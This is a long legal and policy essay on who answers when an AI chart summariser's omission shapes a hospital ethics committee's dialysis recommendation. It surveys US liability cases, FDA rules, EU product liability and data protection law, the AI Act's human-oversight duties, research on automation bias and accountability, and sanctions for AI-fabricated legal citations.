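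The court also relied on Alabama's malpractice statute. The complaints were about medical care, so they came under the statute, but both sides agreed that it didn't cover HeartWise, which was not a healthcare provider. A software company can therefore influence a diagnosis without being covered by malpractice law.

The fraud claim against HeartWise concerned its website. Sampson's mother remembered the family looking at the website together before they booked, and the court found this enough evidence for a trial on whether Sampson had relied on it. One justice disagreed, noting that Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its sign and brochure only after arriving for his appointment. The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors survived because those defendants had never asked the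 judge to dismiss them.

The developer, HeartWise, avoided liability partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, and partly because of how Alicia Sampson framed her complaint and what her experts said. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes the outcome to the licence and so overstates the clause's effect. The court did not rule on whether HeartWise had designed its programme badly, because Sampson had never alleged that, and it did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused the death.

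The decision binds only Alabama's courts, and the software in that case applied fixed rules to measurements. A language model that summarises a chart does more of the work itself. If the dialysis summary left out a refusal to stop treatment, the error was in the vendor's product before any professional exercised judgement. Such an error is more like wrongly entered data than a misread ultrasound, so a lawyer who alleged it clearly might succeed where Alicia Sampson failed.

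If the summary had been complete and the output's only fault had been a bad argument for stopping treatment, the vendor would be in a much stronger position, because weighing the reasons is the committee's job, just as reading the ultrasound was the doctors'.

### How human review can keep a tool unregulated

The promise that a professional will check the output can also keep software outside US medical-device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions:

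- It doesn't process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

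The last condition requires the vendor to enable a review, but not to show that anyone carries one out. The experiments on automation bias suggest that there can be a big difference between enabling a review and actually having one.

In its guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, the FDA recognises that people need time to review a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a professional in an emergency can't be expected to examine the reasoning. But the FDA judges urgency by the medical problem, so a product's status doesn't change when a committee gives itself twelve minutes for a decision that could wait a week.

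Under the guidance, vendors should also explain in plain language how the software works and point out missing information. A summariser can flag a laboratory result that is absent from the chart, but not a note it has overlooked.

Ethics tools fit this scheme awkwardly. The revised guidance allows software to give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Hard ethics cases usually have more than one defensible answer, so a tool whose only recommendation is to stop dialysis would have trouble qualifying. A tool that set out several options with the reasons for each would fit the guidance better and be more useful to the committee.

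The exemption also covers only recommendations to healthcare professionals, and some ethics consultants are philosophers or chaplains. A vendor might avoid the problem by arguing that its tool concerns values, not treatment, or that it only organises records. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can say that it never intended medical use. The FDA would have to reject such arguments before it could regulate the tool. Bettelheim notes that the agency oversees only the healthcare AI that counts as a medical device.

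A vendor saves money by keeping its product outside FDA regulation, but some physicians who use it may have no malpractice coverage for that use. Some malpractice insurers have added terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, and these often limit coverage to FDA-approved uses, according to Medical Economics. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, did not exclude AI in October 2025.

### The EU's new product liability rules

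Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive was adopted in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly does, including AI systems, whether they run on the hospital's computers or over the internet.

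In the dialysis case, the vendor would be the manufacturer of the summariser, and the model developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. A hospital is normally a user, but it could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool outside the vendor's control. A university that plans to retrain a model on its own review board's past decisions should first get legal advice on whether this could make it liable as a manufacturer.

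Two of the directive's provisions undo much of the contract's effect. The vendor can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, and that liability doesn't shrink because someone else, such as the consultant, also made a mistake. Whether a product is defective depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how they will foreseeably use it. Vendors can foresee that busy professionals will sometimes trust a summary without opening the chart. A warning to check everything may not be enough, because under the directive's preamble, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

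The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, says in Medical Brief that patients may struggle to find out how an AI product works, suggest a better design or prove that the AI caused the harm. These rules partly address those difficulties.

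The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use for their work. Many harms from bad ethics advice are not on that list. If a committee follows a poor draft and overrides a patient's religious objection, the patient may be wronged and angry without a medically recognised injury.

It is also uncertain whether the directive covers advice. According to its preamble, information as such is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

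A vendor could compare its draft to that column. The comparison is weak for the missing note, because a summariser is meant to report what is in the chart, and one that leaves out something vital isn't working properly. It is stronger for the recommendation itself, because a court would have to decide what standard of safety people can expect from a machine's moral argument, and there is no agreed test for that. The directive will probably apply more easily to errors of fact in ethics advice than to errors of judgement.

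The directive's effect also depends on national parliaments, which had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. An EU directive doesn't normally let one private party sue another directly. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient there may have to rely largely on the old rules. The old rules also still apply to products that were on the market before the deadline, so a hospital that installed its summariser in 2025 may not benefit unless a later update is big enough to count as a new product.

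### What the American Medical Association wants

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems, and challenges vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

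The association followed this in November with a policy calling for new federal and state laws. According to Bettelheim, these laws would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

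The insurance and disclosure proposals are the easiest to defend. A small vendor may be unable to pay a large claim. Insurance would fix that, but it only helps a patient who can establish that the vendor is liable. Disclosure would help a hospital find out things like how often a summariser leaves out statements of patients' wishes.

The protection for physicians depends heavily on what "as intended" means. The vendor usually defines the intended use, which can include checking every output against the chart. A physician who relied on an unchecked draft would then have used the tool improperly and lost the protection. Legislators who want to avoid this would have to define proper use themselves, or at least require vendors to write instructions that are realistic for a physician with a normal workload.

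In the AMA's example, an AI system uses incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis to make a plausible recommendation that the physician may be unable to verify. That is a good reason to protect physicians in some cases, but not in the dialysis case, because the physician and the consultant could open the chart that contained the note. The proposal protects physicians, so a nurse or philosopher who gives ethics advice might be left with more of the blame.

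Making hospitals answer for tools they require seems fair, since staff who can't refuse a tool have little control over its risks. But deciding what counts as a requirement is difficult. A hospital might let its consultant ignore the summariser but allow too little time to work without it. If only a written order legally counted as a requirement, the hospital could avoid responsibility by not issuing one.

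The AMA represents physicians, and its position serves their interests. In 2025, it told the federal government that worries about liability were making physicians hesitate to adopt AI. It also opposed the section of a proposed federal anti-discrimination rule that would have made users liable for biased algorithms. According to the AMA, the final rule still required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. An ethics committee has good reason to make those efforts anyway, because a model might recommend stopping treatment more readily for disabled patients.

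Hospitals and manufacturers each want the burden of monitoring to fall elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for a hospital to spot. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether it needs a new framework.

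Both groups are partly right. A single hospital may see one serious omission a year and think it was bad luck, while the vendor could see the same omission at fifty hospitals and recognise a pattern. But monitoring an ethics tool requires comparing its drafts with patients' charts, which only the hospital has. The vendor can analyse errors only if hospitals look for them and report them.

### The case for the vendor

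Vendors have a stronger case for limited responsibility than their disclaimers suggest, because they have never met the patient and can't see whether a customer reads the chart, rushes the meeting or uses the tool for something it wasn't built to do. HeartWise couldn't stop the clinic from screening a 29-year-old with a programme for people in their fifties. The developer of a general-purpose model knows even less about how it is used, because another customer might be using the same model to write advertisements.

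The hospital can also prevent many errors more easily than a vendor can. Someone there can search a chart for the patient's wishes in a few minutes, while no vendor can promise that a summariser will never miss anything. If vendors had to pay for every harmful recommendation, they would raise their prices or stop selling to ethics committees. They might also make their models so cautious that the drafts were useless. Some committees would then lose a tool that catches things their members overlook.

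US law already gives this argument some weight. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician, who knows the patient and can judge the risk. Gerke expects the doctrine to leave much of the risk with physicians even if AI products carry better labels. By analogy, a vendor that clearly told the hospital what its summaries tend to omit would have done much of what the law requires. A general warning that AI can make mistakes shouldn't be enough, because it doesn't help a consultant know where to look.

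The doctrine covers warnings, though, not bad design. After Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because their foam was breaking down, patients sued over both the design and the lack of warning. Medical Economics reports that liability ultimately rested with the manufacturer, although physicians had recommended the machines. The comparison helps patients less when a language model's error is easy to check, because a consultant can open a chart but a physician can't inspect the foam inside a sealed machine.

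Because the vendor doesn't know the patient, it shouldn't answer for whether stopping dialysis was right. But that ignorance doesn't excuse selling a chart summariser without testing how often it misses a refusal of treatment, or without linking each statement to its source, since a company can do both without knowing any particular patient. It also doesn't excuse advertising a product as more thorough than it is, which Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise of doing.

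### Who could recover what in the dialysis case

Suppose the patient turns out to have a brother, who learns about the note and sues in the United States. The hospital and physician are the obvious targets, and committee members may have immunity. The brother could also sue the vendor, alleging that the summariser was defective or carelessly designed. He could prove the omission by comparing the chart with the summary, and could propose a better design, such as a separate search for everything the patient said about treatment.

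The vendor would reply that the hospital had promised to make the final decision and that anyone could have checked the chart. A jury might divide the fault between the vendor and the hospital. A fraud claim would probably fail, since the patient never saw the vendor's advertising and so couldn't have relied on it. The brother would find it even harder to hold the model developer liable, because he would have to show that the fault lay in the model rather than in how the vendor used it.

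Even a successful claim might not be worth much. Courts often base compensation for a death on lost income and the loss to dependants, and this patient was seriously ill and supported nobody. Lawyers who work for a share of the award could reasonably turn the case down. A claim for the opposite mistake, keeping a patient alive against their wishes, might be worth even less, because US courts have traditionally been reluctant to award damages for it.

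In an EU country that had adopted the new rules, the brother could claim against the vendor if national law made him the patient's heir. He wouldn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, and neither the contract nor the consultant's mistake would reduce what the vendor owed him. National law would still set the compensation for the death, so he might win more easily but not receive much more.

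The physician and the consultant could recover very little for their damaged reputations because neither had a contract with the vendor. The hospital had one but could recover no more than the cap allowed.

Without the brother, someone would have to ask a court to appoint a representative for the patient's estate, and everyone who knows about the note works for the hospital. The most likely claim against the vendor would then come from the hospital, for up to a year's fees.

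## When the law counts a human review as a real decision

Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. They would have little effect if a person could satisfy them by clicking "approve" on whatever the machine produced, so lawmakers, courts and regulators have tried to define how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. The dialysis committee did more than approve an output, since seven people met and voted, but it isn't clear that they did enough. Most of these laws also don't cover ethics advice.

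### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

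The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an employer could have a clerk confirm every machine rejection and say that the clerk had decided. Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 rule this out. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, closed another loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

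If the lender was the only decision-maker, nobody could be made to explain the score, because SCHUFA, which had calculated it, would have had no duty to do so and the lender generally didn't have the information. The court therefore held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this ruling depends on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

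SCHUFA's defence was much like the contract clause that leaves every final decision to the hospital. A patient's lawyer could therefore argue that a model's draft is already the decision if the committee and the physician nearly always follow it. That argument would stretch the ruling, because a credit agency and a bank are separate organisations, whereas the consultant, the committee and the physician usually work for the same hospital, which can't claim that someone else holds the information. A draft with reasons also gives its readers more to disagree with than a credit score does.

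A high rate of agreement also shouldn't settle whether a committee draws strongly on a model's drafts, because the drafts may simply be good. Practice cases with deliberately flawed drafts would be better evidence.

If the draft did count as the decision, the hospital would find it very hard to comply with Article 22. The article sets stricter conditions for decisions based on health data, requiring either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The dialysis patient couldn't consent, and few countries are likely to have passed a law that lets a machine stop someone's treatment.

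The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. That would help a patient with no family, because a regulator could act without a complaint. But the GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so a regulator who heard about the case a month later might have to investigate how the hospital treats its living patients instead. The rules may also change, since a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

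### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards, such as letting people contest a decision and have a person review it. Hospitals gain less freedom than most organisations because stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

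Parliament left the word "meaningful" largely undefined. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A final version was due later that year, with a statutory code of practice to follow, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

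Lawyers broadly agree on the core of the test. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, which is about recruitment. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) adds that the review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Timing is especially important in an ethics case, because a review next week could still help a rejected job applicant but not the dialysis patient.

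The UK test concerns the person who takes the decision. The committee only advised, so a court would probably ask whether the physician was meaningfully involved, and a physician who had examined the patient and chosen to stop the dialysis could easily say yes. The patient's lawyer might cite the SCHUFA ruling, but EU court decisions made after 2020 don't bind British courts.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

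The GDPR applies to decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act mainly regulates the systems behind them. If a system is high-risk, its provider (usually the vendor) must design it so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
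- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, which in the dialysis case is the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Both articles are about what overseers are able to do, so a vendor and a hospital could largely comply with them by appointing a well-trained consultant who is free to override every draft but never opens a chart. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and expects the duty on awareness to be hard to enforce. That seems right, since a vendor can put a warning on the screen but can't reduce the consultant's caseload.

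These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

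The duties apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The same regulation also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

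### Whether an ethics tool is high-risk

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains when an AI system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product safety law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Annex III list, which covers specific uses in eight areas such as employment, policing and public benefits.

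Ethics advice is not on the high-risk list. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or revoke those services. A private hospital's tool would normally fall outside that entry. In a public hospital, stopping dialysis might look like revoking a service, but the committee is judging whether the treatment is right for the patient, not whether the patient qualifies for it. A tool that ranked patients for scarce dialysis places would be much closer to the entry, since the Commission counts a system that prioritises home-care hours as high-risk. Software that reviews research protocols seems to be outside the list altogether.

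If an ethics tool did fall under Annex III, the vendor couldn't avoid having it classified as high-risk by requiring a human to approve every output. The European Commission considers that human involvement can't change what a system is for. A vendor can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but under the Commission's guidelines the exemption doesn't cover a system that produces a specific recommendation on a case. In one of their examples, an official asks a chatbot legal questions about a person's application for care benefits. The chatbot is high-risk even though the official remains responsible for the final decision.

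The Commission would exempt a system that only summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In the dialysis case, the summary contained the critical error and nobody did that review. A product that also drafted the recommendation would probably lose the exemption, because the Commission assesses connected components as one system if together they influence an individual decision.

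Selling an assistant as general-purpose doesn't necessarily exempt its developer from the rules. If the developer's terms and marketing present the assistant as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties.

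### California's rule for insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

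The governor signed the bill about a year and a half after the report on Cigna's 1.2-second reviews. A doctor who rejects claims in batches without opening the files hasn't considered any patient's history, so the bill would forbid that for decisions on medical necessity. It is less clear how the bill applies to a doctor who opens the file for thirty seconds, since it sets no minimum time for a review. California's deadlines for insurers' decisions also encourage speed.

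The bill restricts only decisions to refuse, delay or change care, so software may still approve care by itself. That makes sense for insurance, where the main worry is that a company will refuse treatment to save money. It would be a poor model for ethics advice, because continuing dialysis against a patient's wishes is also a serious wrong.

The bill does not cover hospital ethics committees. If the dialysis patient lived in California, the bill would require a qualified professional to consider the patient's history before an insurer could decide that dialysis was no longer medically necessary, but not before an ethics committee recommended stopping dialysis.

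### Five criteria and the dialysis case

These laws have different purposes, but together they suggest five criteria for a real human decision. The reviewer needs competence, information, enough time and the authority to depart from the machine's output, and must actually consider the case. None of the laws specifies how much time is enough, but the other requirements would achieve little if the reviewer had too little time.

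| Criterion | Main legal source | Dialysis committee | Attending physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | EU guidelines on Article 22, AI Act, SB 1120 | Probably knew little about how summaries fail | Knew the medicine, but perhaps not that a model was involved |
| Information | EU guidelines on Article 22, SB 1120 | A page or two of draft | Had access to the full chart |
| Time | Implied by the others | Twelve minutes | Could have waited |
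| Authority to depart | EU guidelines on Article 22, UK test, AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Actual consideration | UK test, SB 1120 | Considered the draft, not the chart | Relied on the committee for the patient's wishes |

The committee clearly meets only the criterion of authority, which is also the easiest for a hospital to write into a policy. The power to reject a draft is of little use to members who have no information that would lead them to reject it. It therefore seems best to require a review to meet every criterion, rather than let strength on one make up for weakness on another.

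The physician does better, and a court might well accept that the physician made a real decision. But the physician's competence was in kidney disease, and the mistake was about what the patient wanted. A person can think carefully about a case and still rely on a summary for the decisive question. A hospital would properly have to apply the criteria to each main component of the recommendation, including the medical facts, the patient's wishes and the moral judgement. Neither the committee nor the physician considered the evidence about the patient's wishes.

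None of these laws clearly applies to an advisory ethics opinion:

- Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions, so it would normally apply to the physician's act and not to the committee's advice. The SCHUFA ruling might extend it to a draft that practically settles the outcome, but that argument is untested.
- The UK rules have the same limit, without a binding SCHUFA ruling to stretch them.
- The AI Act's oversight duties would apply only if the tool were high-risk, which most ethics tools probably aren't unless they count as medical devices.
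- SB 1120 applies only to insurers and health plans.

Research ethics committees make binding decisions, but mostly about studies rather than individuals, so the privacy rules fit them badly too. In the United States, the Common Rule's requirement that members vote on a study is more relevant than any of these laws. A hospital can still adopt the five criteria as its own policy, and a patient's lawyer might cite them as evidence of what a careful committee would do.

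### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that laws like these wrongly assume people can reliably oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people defer to algorithms too readily and, when they do override them, often override the wrong outputs. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency that couldn't defend a tool on its own merits can defend it by promising that a human will catch the errors, and can blame that human when an error gets through.

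The dialysis hospital could have reasoned this way. A manager who knew that the summariser sometimes left out refusals of treatment might have rejected it, but might also have bought it on the assumption that the consultant would check. Nobody had to show that consultants catch such omissions.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and give evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve the tool. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as a promising way to improve on the Act.

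Green's evidence comes largely from tools such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding on bail. Unlike these tools, an ethics draft gives reasons, which a committee can check against the chart. But the experiments on moral advice suggest that people don't check reasons very carefully, so this difference is a weak ground for exempting ethics committees from the criticism.

One could reply that Green is too pessimistic about what people can do. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who already had the right answer usually kept it when the model was wrong. Oversight can evidently work to some extent, and how well probably depends on its design. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, with measures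 such as collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. This proposal is closer to Green's view than it sounds, since Green also wants proof that a particular arrangement works.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people involved in a decision can justify it or protect the dignity of those it affects, as well as catch errors, and that lawmakers should specify which role they have in mind. Even if an ethics committee's review didn't reduce the model's errors, a patient's family would still need someone who could give reasons for the recommendation and reconsider them. A person who only reads out the model's reasons doesn't fill that role.

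Green's alternative has practical problems as well. Voters and legislators don't normally review the software that a private hospital buys. A hospital board could also approve a justification without scrutiny as easily as a committee could approve a draft. A patients' council or the community members of the ethics committee could take on some of the public's role, though committee members who want the tool to save them work would have a conflict of interest.

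The demand for evidence is easier to adopt. Before buying a summariser, a hospital could test whether its consultants catch planted flaws, and it could repeat the test once the tool is in use. If they miss most of the flaws in the time they have on an ordinary day, the hospital shouldn't rely on their review to make the tool safe. A small hospital with one consultant would learn little from its own test, so it would need results from a larger hospital or a professional body. It would also have to give its consultant at least as much time as the people in that test had.

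## How sign-off rules and records tie a recommendation to a named person

In a sign-off, a named person approves a recommendation on the record and accepts responsibility for it. Signing might make that person check the draft more carefully, which would protect patients. The record also shows whom to question afterwards, which helps with accountability but comes too late for a patient who has already died. A hospital can easily end up with someone to blame but no better checking, and the signer is then likely to become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

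### Whether accountable people check more carefully

In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors when people use an automated aid. Students did a simulated flying task with an aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction, and they had accurate instruments to check it against. Participants who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who didn't. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. A hospital that judges its consultant mainly on turnaround time should therefore not expect that accountability to make the consultant check more carefully.

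The results for professional pilots were weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told pilots in a flight simulator that they would be accountable, but this did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots to begin with. An earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), also linked its results to whether people felt accountable. Pilots already work under strict accountability, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. A community volunteer on an ethics committee might react more strongly.

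Researchers have since tried something similar with AI that recommends job applicants. They reminded some participants that they were responsible for the decision and warned others that the system could make errors. Only the warning led people to check more. Reminding signers of their responsibility may therefore achieve nothing, so a sign-off form should list what the tool tends to leave out. Nobody seems to have tested whether signing changes how people review a language model's ethics advice.

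Timing probably matters too. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and which cares more about how they decided than what they decided. People who learn this after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. Most sign-offs come at the end of a process, so someone who first learns then that they will have to answer for a recommendation will probably defend it rather than re-examine it.

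Signing a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom does not seem to make people more honest. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in five experiments with 4,559 people, or in a direct repeat of an experiment from a 2012 paper. The 2012 paper had reported the effect for tax and insurance forms. Researchers believed it for several years, and government agencies adopted the idea. All five people who wrote that paper were also on the 2020 team. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021 (Many Co-Authors, *Living #100*, 2023), after other researchers found signs that someone had fabricated data in it.

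The wording of a declaration may matter more than its position. In a later experiment, researchers tested 21 honesty pledges with more than 21,000 people playing a game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the pledges raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But these experiments were about lying for money, and the dialysis committee's members were inattentive, not dishonest. A pledge might stop someone from falsely claiming to have opened the chart, but it wouldn't help them notice what a summary had left out.

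### What a lawyer's signature certifies

For decades, American lawyers have vouched for the quality of their work by signing it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had signed court papers alleging forgery without properly investigating the allegation. The trial judge split a $100,000 penalty between the lawyer and his firm, but the U.S. Supreme Court held, eight to one, that Rule 11 allowed a penalty only against the lawyer. The Court said that a lawyer who signs represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment", and cannot leave that to a trusted subordinate. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the lawyer and the firm could both be held accountable and that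 penalising firms would encourage them to monitor their lawyers. The rule changed in 1993, and a firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. A hospital should copy the later version, because a rule that penalises only the signer gives managers no reason to provide time for checking.

Two years after *Pavelic*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that good faith isn't enough and that a signer must make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. A publisher called Business Guides planted false entries in its directories to catch copiers, and accused a competitor of copying ten of them. A judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information. The company had acted on a faulty internal list, and nobody had shown bad faith.

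A lower court official had been more lenient with the company's lawyers, who at first relied on their client, apparently under time pressure. He excused them for the first filing, but not for failing to check the other seven entries properly after they learned that three of the ten were wrong. By the same reasoning, a consultant might be excused for trusting a good summariser in an emergency, but not for trusting the rest of a summary after finding a serious omission in it.

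### What happened when lawyers signed AI's mistakes

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). By November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 similar incidents worldwide (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, so the total greatly overstates how often lawyers have failed. It also omits invented citations that no court noticed and includes some incidents in which AI use was only alleged.

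Counts for the UK are much smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list of confirmed and suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists who searched published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

The penalties for lawyers who file false AI citations can be severe. A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

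Yet Charlotin still logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Penalties may also have helped, since nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers would have filed without them. But they didn't reliably change the behaviour even of people who had just been caught. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left in the false statements of law.

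Signatures have worked better at identifying who must answer. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer said she had not used generative AI to write that part and couldn't explain where the citations came from. The court never established their origin and didn't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations however they produce them. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

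Responsibility for a signed document can extend beyond the last person to sign it. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. An ethics record should therefore include when the signer received the draft and how much time they had to review it.

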